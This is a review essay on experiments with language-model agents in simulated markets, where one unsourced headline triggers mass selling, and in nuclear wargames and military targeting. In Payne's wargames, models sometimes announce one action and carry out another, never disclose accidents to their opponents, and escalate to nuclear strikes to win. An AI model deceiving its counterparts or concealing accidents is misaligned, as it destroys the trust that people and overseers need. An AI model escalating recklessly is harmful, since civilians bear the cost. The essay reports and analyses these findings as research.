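The Flash Crash and Knight's collapse happened before language models could trade. To learn how language-model agents might behave in a crisis, researchers build artificial markets and run the same shock many times, with and without the agents. Because everything else stays the same, these experiments can isolate the agents' effect better than market records can. But the researchers also choose who else trades, how prices move and what the agents can see, and those choices affect the result.

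### Why shared errors don't average out

Large crowds often judge well because individual mistakes cancel out. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examine whether this still happens when the crowd consists of language models. They split each trader's order into a part that responds to the gap between the share's price and its fundamental value (what it is really worth), and a remainder. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, the $20 gap explains some of the buying, and the remainder might come from a recent trend or a gloomy comment.

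Suppose there are N traders. Each trader's remainder has a variance of σ², which measures how widely it varies from one situation to the next. Any two traders' remainders have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. The average remainder then has a variance of

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term on the right-hand side shrinks as the number of traders, N, grows. The second term doesn't contain N, so adding traders can't bring the total below it.

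To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. A single model had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The formula then gives these variances for the average of a crowd:

| Number of traders | If remainders were unrelated | With the measured correlation |
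|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.0100 |

Even an unlimited crowd of such models is therefore only about as good as two independent traders.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, as measured by two general tests unrelated to trading. Capability and having the same supplier together accounted for about half of the variation in correlation across the 21 pairs of models. Sharing a supplier had no significant effect, so Ross and colleagues argue that buying models from different companies doesn't address the main cause. The evidence for this is thin because few of the pairs shared a supplier. Their list contains two models from each of four companies (eight models, although the text mentions seven), and any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. An effect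 could easily go unnoticed in so few pairs.

The method also counts it as correlation when two models both react sensibly to an analyst's opinion, so a shared remainder isn't always a shared mistake. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that remainders can be well reasoned. Weaker models may answer more erratically, which would make them look less correlated. However, Ross and colleagues cite a study from outside finance that suggests models also share real errors. It found about 60 per cent agreement on incorrect answers among more than 350 language models.

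### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Traders who all make the same correct judgment can bring a share's price to its true value faster. Ross and colleagues tested this in an artificial market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's value jumped from 100 to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some traders were copies of a single language model, which received a noisy estimate of the value, and the rest bought and sold at random.

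With all three models tested, the tracking error (the average distance between price and value) fell steadily as the share of AI traders rose. When all the traders were AIs, it was between 1.3 and 2.1. The model that traded most aggressively on a given gap between price and value had the lowest error.

The result reversed when all the traders read the same misleading commentary, and the tracking error rose with the proportion of AI traders. In every round, each trader received eight comments claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as in a market of purely random traders. Generic comments that pointed in different directions did not have this effect.

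With the generic comments, every AI order pushed the price towards the true value. With the misleading ones, that share fell to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most capable of the three was misled most often, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Ross and colleagues also ran each condition only five times in the first experiment and three times in the second.

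The test was also severe, because the comments were unanimous for 100 rounds and included an instruction, and the agents couldn't check them against another source. Random traders avoided being misled only because they don't read comments. Human traders might have been misled too, so the experiment doesn't show that AI traders would do worse than people. Each market also contained copies of a single model, so the experiment didn't test whether correlation between different models makes prices less stable.

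Ross and colleagues describe how similar problems could arise in medical billing, though they have no data on it. Hospitals' AI might word records to increase payments, while insurers' AI looks for reasons to refuse payment. A flaw shared by the models on either side could affect thousands of claims at once.

### One headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, calculated how many agents it takes for shared behaviour to crash a market. They first measured how three models from 2026 trade. Each model held 300 shares and saw the price changes of the last five minutes, and sometimes also saw an unsourced headline saying the SEC was investigating the company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

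Without the headline, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in that situation too, but often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares.

Wang and Saxena then used these responses to control up to 800 agents in an artificial market for a share worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, because one published trading agent takes about that long to reason. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below $100.

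The price falls further when the same number of shares is sold faster. Someone who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, and the price falls until the other traders buy at that rate, about $2.50 below the true value. In the simulation, the fall was 2.6 per cent. A group of 400 agents owns the same number of shares, but nearly all of them sell within four minutes of the headline, at almost 500 shares a second. That rate alone would push the price down by about $6. The average fall in the simulation was larger, at 9.6 per cent, because the agents also sell in blocks of 300 and trading becomes harder as price swings grow. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1 per cent.

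Wang and Saxena defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 per cent within the hour. After the headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs, 200 agents in 92 per cent and 300 in every run. A market could therefore seem safe as the number of agents grows, then become fragile after a fairly small further increase.

Agents can also deepen a crash that they didn't start. In a test without a headline, a large sale similar to the one in 2010 lowered the price by 9.2 per cent. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the fall grew to 17.3 per cent, because they sold as the price dropped. Luna agents made no difference, and 800 Gemini agents increased the fall only to 11.6 per cent. So how a model responds to falling prices can matter more than how many agents use it.

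When the 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the crash deepened from 17.3 to 35.9 per cent. In the delay model's terms, the fault grew faster while the strength of correction stayed the same. This is direct evidence for one part of the claim, that faster decisions are destabilising, but only in a simulation where nobody else sped up.

When the agents' decision cycles varied from one minute to ten, 400 agents caused a flash crash after the headline in 13 per cent of runs, instead of all of them. With 600 agents, there was still a crash in 97 per cent of runs. People would probably react at even more varied times, since some would be asleep or at work. Part of the danger from agents may therefore be that they act at the same time.

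Mixing the three models helped less after the headline, because all of them tended to sell. With 200 agents, the mixed group still crashed the market in 92 per cent of runs. Mixing did limit the crash that began with a large sale, to 12.8 per cent with 400 agents, because a third of them followed Luna and didn't react to prices.

Such tests are harder to interpret when models remember the events. Wang and Saxena also showed the models the false post about explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's hacked account. Gemini sold in 28 per cent of cases when the text named President Obama, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It sold in 96 per cent of cases when "the President" replaced his name. A test that replays famous events can therefore make a model look more careful than it would be with new ones.

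### Which safeguards worked

Wang and Saxena also tested several safeguards with 400 agents. The table shows the average deepest fall, in per cent, when the agents used DeepSeek's responses.

| | False headline | Moderate sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange-style pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Loss limit that stops an agent trading | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
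| Automatic halt on agents' orders | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The exchange-style pause copied a US rule for large stocks. The rule stops the price from moving more than 5 per cent from its average over the previous five minutes, and pauses trading if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. A safeguard like this, designed for sudden jumps, can miss a slower fall that is just as deep. In 300 runs with the false headline and either 200 or 400 agents, the pause never started, because the agents' sales arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

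The automatic halt worked better because it responded to smaller movements. It froze agents' orders for ten minutes when the price fell unusually far within a minute, without waiting for a language model to reason about the fall. But it also triggered in calm markets, about 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and about 2.4 times an hour with 400 Gemini agents.

The loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 per cent, but let it keep its shares. A stop-loss order, which sells the shares at that point, turned 400 of 450 shocks into falls of more than half the share price, because each round of selling pushed other agents past their own limits. A stop-loss can protect one investor but endanger the market if everyone uses the same one.

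Some of these safeguards are already mandatory for older trading systems. The US rule that Knight Capital broke requires brokers to block orders above preset limits, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to have a way to cancel all their unfilled orders. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven language-model trading systems and found that none enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. But these were research prototypes that couldn't place orders with a broker, and a company that connected one to a real account could add such limits.

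The number of agents needed for a crash also depends on the market. With twice as many traders ready to buy below the true value, 200 agents never caused a flash crash after the headline, but 400 always did. Wang and Saxena's main market resembles a thinly traded stock, in which selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes moves the price by 2.6 per cent. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run.

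### Investors who run and investors who disagree

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, studied AI investors who have to decide whether to leave a mutual fund. The choice resembles the decision to run or stay in Danielsson and Uthemann's model. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. Anyone who withdraws receives 1. To pay out that amount, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each withdrawal leaves less for those who stay. An investor who stays receives

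2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1, and W is the number of investors who withdraw. If θ is 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.2 if nobody withdraws, but only 0.79 if 29 others do. Staying and withdrawing pay the same when 20 others withdraw. Withdrawing is always better if θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better if θ is above about 0.77. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

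Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investors. The first used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method that keeps a score for each choice in each situation. After each round, the new score is a weighted average of the old score (90 per cent) and the latest payoff (10 per cent). These investors practised for 500,000 rounds, experimenting less and less often. The second kind used a language model, DeepSeek R1, which received a written description of the game and reasoned about it before deciding.

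When the return from staying was certain, the Q-learning investors behaved sensibly. They all withdrew when the economy was weak and all stayed when it was strong, switching together when θ, the strength of the economy, reached about 0.56. Anand and colleagues then introduced a risk that the fund would fail, with θ as the probability that it succeeds. If the fund failed, everyone who stayed received nothing. The average return from staying did not change, but the Q-learning investors now withdrew even when the economy was strong.

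The reason is the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will also avoid cold ones. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else withdraws, so staying pays 2 four times out of five and 1.6 on average. If an investor's score for staying is 1.6, one failure lowers it to 1.44. Five failures in a row lower it to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1, so the investor withdraws. From then on it rarely stays, so it rarely gets the good results that would raise the score. Its withdrawals also reduce the payoff for the others, which makes them more likely to leave.

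Five failures in a row happen only about once in 3,000 attempts, but training lasts long enough for such rare streaks to matter. If the training settings made each new payoff count for 1 per cent of the score instead of 10, the same change would take 47 failures in a row. The excessive runs are therefore a danger of this way of learning, and a bank that uses a different algorithm, or trains the same one differently, may be less exposed to them.

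The risk of failure barely affected the language-model investors. In their written reasoning, they compared average payoffs and almost always identified the correct number of withdrawals at which leaving becomes better. However, when θ was in the middle range, some assumed that the others would stay, some assumed that the others would withdraw, and some treated both as equally likely, even though their instructions were identical. Anand and colleagues had set the model to answer as consistently as possible, but tiny numerical differences between runs still led to different decisions.

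This disagreement makes the outcome less predictable but isn't necessarily a sign of fragility. If 15 of the 30 investors withdraw when θ is 0.6, those who stay receive 1.07, more than the 1 they would get by leaving. But a fund manager would find it harder to decide how much cash to keep ready.

The language-model investors reasoned more alike when each received a slightly different private estimate of the economy's strength. All of them then used the same kind of rule, withdrawing if their own estimate fell below a certain level. The estimates also helped them judge what the others would probably do. At a θ of 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. The Q-learning investors withdrew too often when the private estimates were imprecise, but they no longer all withdrew at once.

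Together with Wang and Saxena's results, this suggests that a shared model leads to herd-like behaviour mainly when the situation gives every copy the same clear reason to act. A headline about an investigation gave such a reason, but in the mutual fund game each investor had to guess what the others would do. However, Anand and colleagues tested only one language model, and each simulated investor made a single decision using exact payoff formulas. A real saver's agent would read the news and might see that others were already withdrawing. The experiment also did not test the effect of speed, because all the investors chose at once.

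### Joining the bubble

In a market that lasts longer, agents can learn from each other's behaviour. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a laboratory experiment from 2008 with 15 language models in place of people. Six participants forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods and earned points for accuracy. Their average forecast determined the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

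The asset was worth 60, and if everyone forecast 60, the price was 60. But if everyone forecast 100, the price was 98, so a forecast that was too high almost came true. Groups of people formed price bubbles in five out of six markets.

When all six participants used the same model, results varied widely between models. Four models formed a bubble every time, and a fifth did so in 40 per cent of runs. In the largest bubbles, prices rose close to the limit of 1,000. Three others, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. In this experiment, some AI participants stabilised the price more than people did.

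The results became unpredictable when Saxena and colleagues combined six different models in one market. Only two of the six formed bubbles on their own, but the mixed market did so in about half of 50 runs. In 12 per cent of runs, the first half was fairly calm and a bubble formed in the second. The runs differed only in the randomness of the models' answers. Diversity made the outcome less certain here, although the theory of crowding treats it as a protection. Saxena and colleagues tested only one such mixture.

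In a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that extrapolates trends, the stabilising models GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash both forecast 60 at first but then started to follow the trend. Switching made sense because if five participants forecast 1,000 and one keeps forecasting 60, the price is about 806 and the one forecasting 60 earns nothing.

GPT-5 Mini mixed cautious methods, which slowed the bubbles down. Gemini tried to predict what the others would forecast, which made the bubbles shorter and sharper. Gemini earned 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen participants in the same market. GPT-5 Mini earned 320. If firms choose their models by profit, as the theory of competition suggests, they would prefer Gemini, which made this market more volatile.

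Gemini may have had an unfair advantage. It sometimes mentioned the price formula, which was not in its instructions, and it recognised the 2008 experiment when asked. Saxena and colleagues think that memory doesn't explain their main results, because no model recalled how high the original bubbles had risen and none copied the human results exactly. A more basic limitation is that participants earned points only for predicting the price, so they couldn't profit by selling an overpriced asset, as investors in a real market might.

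### How far present markets resemble the experiments

Machine learning is already common in trading, but language-model agents are much newer. Algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other major markets, according to research cited in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026). The experiments with Q-learning are therefore closer to current practice than those with language models. But Q-learning is a simple stand-in for the systems trading firms use, and firms rarely publish how those systems work.

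Individuals mostly use language models for advice. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Lloyds Banking Group in which 56 per cent of UK adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year. Of those, 37 per cent used it for investment research and recommendations. If a chatbot gives thousands of people the same advice, their decisions may become correlated, but each person still has to read the advice and place an order, which spreads their trades over hours or days. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, even a few minutes' variation in timing made crashes less likely.

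Some agents do trade by themselves. Wang and Saxena cite a report from the US broker Robinhood that, by September 2026, more than 150,000 accounts had agents that could trade. They note that the 1,500 agents that always crashed their deeper simulated market would be about 1 per cent of these accounts. However, those agents all owned the same share, followed the same model and received the headline at almost the same time. The number of accounts doesn't show how often these conditions occur together, how much money the agents control or how many customers require approval before each trade. A broker could find out from its own records, if these include the model behind each order.

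Most research on trading agents can't answer these questions either. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies, including 80 that tested systems able to choose trades and follow the results. Only 47 of those reported trading costs, which can turn an apparent profit into a loss. Many such tests use historical prices, which stay the same whatever the agent does. These tests can show whether one agent would have made money, but not what happens when thousands sell together.

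Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech on 16 November 2026 that greater reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour and disrupt markets, CNA reported. He also warned that AI agents acting for bank customers could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, even if the customers had authorised them. In the run on Silicon Valley Bank, customers had to open an app and decide to move their money, whereas an agent could move it overnight. Barr added that banks may be unable to tell whether a customer has authorised an agent.

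These are warnings about what could happen, and none of the experiments tested a run on a bank by customers' agents. Anand and colleagues' language-model investors didn't abandon a sound fund, which is somewhat reassuring. But Wang and Saxena's agents sold everything after one unsourced headline, so an agent's decision may depend heavily on what it has read.

The speed of AI development gives supervisors another reason to prepare early. At the ECB's annual forum in June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, noted that the length of software task the latest models can complete had been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in 2019. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that "we should be prepared for further technology surprises." However, progress on software tasks doesn't show how many investors will let agents trade.

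Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

In a Federal Reserve survey published three days before Barr's speech, 87 per cent of respondents named AI as a significant risk to the financial system. CNA reports that they pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI projects and the possibility that disappointing AI earnings could pull down the stock market. The 87 per cent could therefore include respondents who had never considered what trading agents might do, so the figure does not show that the financial industry shares Barr's concern.

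## Wargame experiments: escalation and time pressure

No two states have ever fired nuclear weapons at each other, so researchers have no record of how leaders behave in such a war. Instead, they use wargames, in which players lead states through an imagined crisis and face the consequences of their decisions for the rest of the game. In recent years, researchers have also used language models as players.

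These games bear on two separate questions, whether AI systems tend to choose escalation regardless of how long they have to decide, and whether faster decisions cause escalation regardless of who makes them. A cautious AI system could start a war by reacting to a false alarm before anyone had checked it, and an aggressive one could recommend war even after weeks of deliberation.

### What models choose

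Much of this research builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera and colleagues (2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, by Elbaum and Panter (2025), describes and reuses the earlier study's design. One language model played eight invented countries, each with its own history and goals, through a 14-day crisis. Each day, the countries chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a language model summarised the results for the next day.

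Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. According to Elbaum and Panter, all five escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained further with rewards for answers that people preferred.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play longer games against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

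The models had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne gave each option a number, hidden from the models. A full-scale conventional assault was 80, a limited nuclear strike on a military target was 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000.

At least one side reached 450 or more in 95 per cent of the 21 games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the range also includes threats to destroy cities, so the figure may overstate how often nuclear weapons were used. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the simulation's random accidents twice turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into an all-out attack. Eight of the 30 options involved a concession, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions.

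*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions instead of whole games, and its results look much less escalatory. Each of its 76 escalation scenarios offered five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers were nuclear, and nearly all of those were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also chose not to escalate more often than any other model.

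Part of the gap between 1.9 and 95 per cent comes from what each study counted. Payne counted games, which averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision independently had a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap may come from the game's rules and from opponents provoking each other. In Payne's games, the other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

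The models' answers in the benchmark were also unstable. Across five runs that differed only in the order of the options, the answer stayed the same for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An official who asked a model once therefore could not count on the same recommendation the next time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

### Small changes in the instructions

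Elbaum and Panter tested how easily a user could reduce escalation. They repeated the version of Rivera and colleagues' game that began without a conflict, using the small model Mistral-7B. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and added short instructions to the prompt, running each setting ten times.

| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
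| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Added advice on how escalation works | 8% |
| Model must first weigh its goals against the risks | 28% |
| Model must first consider how to de-escalate | 57% |

Even with the most effective instruction, some escalation occurred over the 14 days. The scores also don't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one small model. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve escalation, a badly worded prompt might also increase it.

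Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found changes in both directions. Nine models advised the only nuclear-armed side in a board game about an invented resource. Each model made one decision, in the final round, when launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't retaliate. In one scenario the model's side was already certain to win, so launching served no purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of English runs, but never when prompted in Japanese.

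Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. The table shows how often the model launched in that scenario over 30 runs per combination.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned moral costs or the deaths of civilians, although the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, but can't check this against the models' training data.

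Telling Claude Sonnet to write out all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, so more deliberation doesn't always produce more restraint. That analysis seems to have focused on winning, whereas Elbaum and Panter's model escalated less when it had to consider de-escalation.

Language made little difference to five of the nine models, which launched in nearly every condition. One of them, GPT-5.2, had a launch rate of at least 93 per cent in every condition. In some of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models, so a model that is cautious in one test may not be in another. One difference between the tests is that Touchent's models always played the last round.

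### A deadline in turn 15

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The other nine had only a general limit of 40 turns. In one game where a model's reasoning took the deadline into account, GPT-5.2 and Claude were competing for the last accessible deposits of certain rare earth minerals. Whoever held more territory at the end of turn 15 would get them all.

- In the five turns before the last, GPT-5.2 announced a full-scale conventional assault each time and then carried it out.
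- At the start of turn 15, Claude noted that its opponent had kept its word for five turns and had no reason to change tactics. It forecast another conventional assault.
- GPT-5.2 was behind on territory. It reasoned that it would lose everything unless it was ahead when the turn ended, and that there was "no future turn to recover". It recognised that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous and could bring retaliation, but weighed this against certain defeat.
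- GPT-5.2 chose a limited nuclear strike and won. The game ended before Claude could respond.

The deadline made a strike more rewarding on the last turn. Suppose a strike gains 3 points of territory and the enemy's retaliation then takes away 4. The attacker ends up 1 point worse off on any earlier turn but 3 points better off on the last, because the game ends before the enemy can retaliate. A real crisis has no such last turn, since the enemy of a country that used a nuclear weapon to win a mining concession could still retaliate the next day.

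The deadline was also measured in turns rather than minutes, and GPT-5.2 went through the same steps of reasoning on turn 15 as on turn 1. The game therefore tests the effect of an opportunity about to close rather than the effect of having to decide in a hurry. Wang and Saxena came closer to testing speed in their market simulation. When they shortened the time between decisions, the crash deepened.

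Across all the games, only one of the three models escalated much more under a deadline. The table shows the average level of each model's actions on Payne's scale and its wins against the other models.

| | Average level, no deadline | Average level, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
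| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached 450 or more in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Although there were few games, chance would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a hundred if the games were independent.

A bigger problem is that the games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. In one, the models were told that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini chose all-out war in that scenario on turn 4, long before the 15-turn limit, so the story may have mattered more than the deadline. In another, the models were told that defeat would mean the end of the government and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. Running the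 same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

In the scenario about the government's survival, a deadline and a random accident together led to an all-out nuclear attack. On turn 18 of 20, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. Its opponent, Gemini, predicted conventional war on turn 19 too, because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes on military targets, which the accident turned into the all-out attack.

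Such accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation notified the model responsible and prompted it to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did. Opponents tended to treat the accidents as deliberate aggression, so a small random event could cause further escalation.

### Machine speed with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the US research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which human players used AI and autonomous military systems. The players chose how much their systems could do without approval, and used these settings to show resolve. The speed of the systems led to escalation that nobody intended.

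This suggests one way speed could cause a war. A commander who lets a ship's defences fire without approval may deter an attack, but gives up the time someone would need to notice a mistake. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A fast system might therefore miss an enemy's attempt to stop.

RAND calls its work exploratory. A single wargame can't show how often such escalation would happen, or how much of it came from speed rather than from the scenario and the players. The wargame also predates language-model agents, so its lesson is about automated military systems more generally.

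In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, ran a more controlled experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Stability*. It randomly assigned 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security to two groups and had them respond to a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. One group received information about the rival's AI capabilities, while the other was told that these were unknown. The groups' choices did not differ significantly in the first round.

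CSIS takes this as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. But the experiment varied only what players knew about the rival's AI. The rival's moves followed a script, and no machine acted faster than the players could follow. With 29 players, the experiment would also probably have missed all but very large differences between the groups, such as a response chosen by a quarter of one group and three quarters of the other.

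The players' discussions still show how experienced people may use time when they have it. Both groups looked for ways to de-escalate, and the group that didn't know the rival's capabilities put more effort into diplomacy. If machines took that time away, players might lose the chance to send an envoy or question an intelligence report.

The danger of speed may also depend on which weapons each side has. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to use AI in ways that encourage escalation at machine speed if they are confident they could strike back after an attack. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits Schelling's point that fear of a surprise attack can make both sides strike early. CSIS gave both fictional powers the ability to strike back, so it may have tested one of the safer situations.

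A fair test of AI in wargames also needs human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to the passage that Touchent quotes, the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario. Payne had no human players, so we can't tell from his games whether people would have used fewer nuclear weapons under the same rules.

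### Playing to win and giving advice

Those rules rewarded escalation, so a model that escalates in such a game may simply be playing it well. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated more. The most extreme nuclear threats counted in full only after either side had reached the level of nuclear use. Deaths did not affect who won, and a side that launched an all-out nuclear attack could still win unless its opponent launched one on the same turn.

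Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object more broadly that wargames exist to study human judgment, so games between models provide data about models rather than about how people would fight a nuclear war. They aren't surprised that models escalate, because the models' training data contains far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in that data.

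No state is known to give a language model the role it has in these games. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make such decisions.

He and Jensen and colleagues defend the research on other grounds. Language models could still influence a leader by summarising intelligence or drafting the list of options. If the model left a concession off the list, a leader in a hurry might not notice. The risk would be greater if staff tended to accept whatever the software suggested.

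The differences between models support this defence. In Touchent's English runs, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, while GPT-5.2 always did. If the rules alone explained the results, the models should have behaved alike. The models' own tendencies therefore also affect the results, and a government's choice of supplier could affect the advice it gets.

These tendencies are less certain to carry over when a model advises a leader instead of playing one. A model told to win may act differently from one asked to list options, and Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that staff could get less escalatory advice by asking for ways to de-escalate. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI systems belong in wargames because they will be part of the processes the games simulate, but that researchers need to calibrate them first.

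A more direct test would give experienced teams the same crisis and randomly vary whether they receive a model's advice and whether they have ten minutes or two hours to decide. If the teams with ten minutes escalated more even without advice, time pressure would be a cause of escalation on its own. If the advice led to more escalation only when time was short, the danger would come from combining advice with time pressure.

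## Field reports: AI in military targeting and command

Language models commanded imaginary states in the wargames, but real armed forces mostly use AI at lower levels, to find targets and pass them to the people who approve and carry out strikes. Public information about this comes largely from officers, companies that sell the systems, and journalists' unnamed sources. Armed forces keep the detailed records secret, so outsiders can't check most of the figures.

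### From detection to damage assessment

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main decision-support system for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage for objects that might appear only briefly, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to practise the whole targeting cycle.

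| Step | What people do | What Maven adds |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find, identify and locate a possible target | Highlights images for an analyst to review |
| Decide | Check that the target is lawful, rank it and approve the strike | Carries the request through the chain of command |
| Assign | Match the target with a unit and a weapon | Presents the available options |
| Strike | Fire at the target | Shows where friendly forces are |
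| Assess | Examine the damage | Stores the assessments |

AI mainly speeds up finding targets and passing information between people. It does not make aircraft fly faster, and someone still has to judge whether a target is lawful. Suppose analysts need five hours to find a target and one hour to check it. If AI cuts the search to five minutes, checking goes from a sixth of the total time to more than nine tenths. A commander who wants to go faster still can then save little time except by shortening the check.

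### What armed forces and companies report

Probasco reports that in exercises with Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This is the best-known figure about Maven. Probasco's team interviewed unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors, watched one exercise, and left out details of a system still in use. Readers can't check how the corps measured performance, and hitting practice targets is easier than telling fighters from civilians.

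Such figures can also change as people repeat them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco's study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed for accurate targeting, but her comparison shows a hundredfold difference in the number of staff. On targeting time, C4ISRNet reported an Army officer's claim in 2024 that a "target pass" now took less than a minute.

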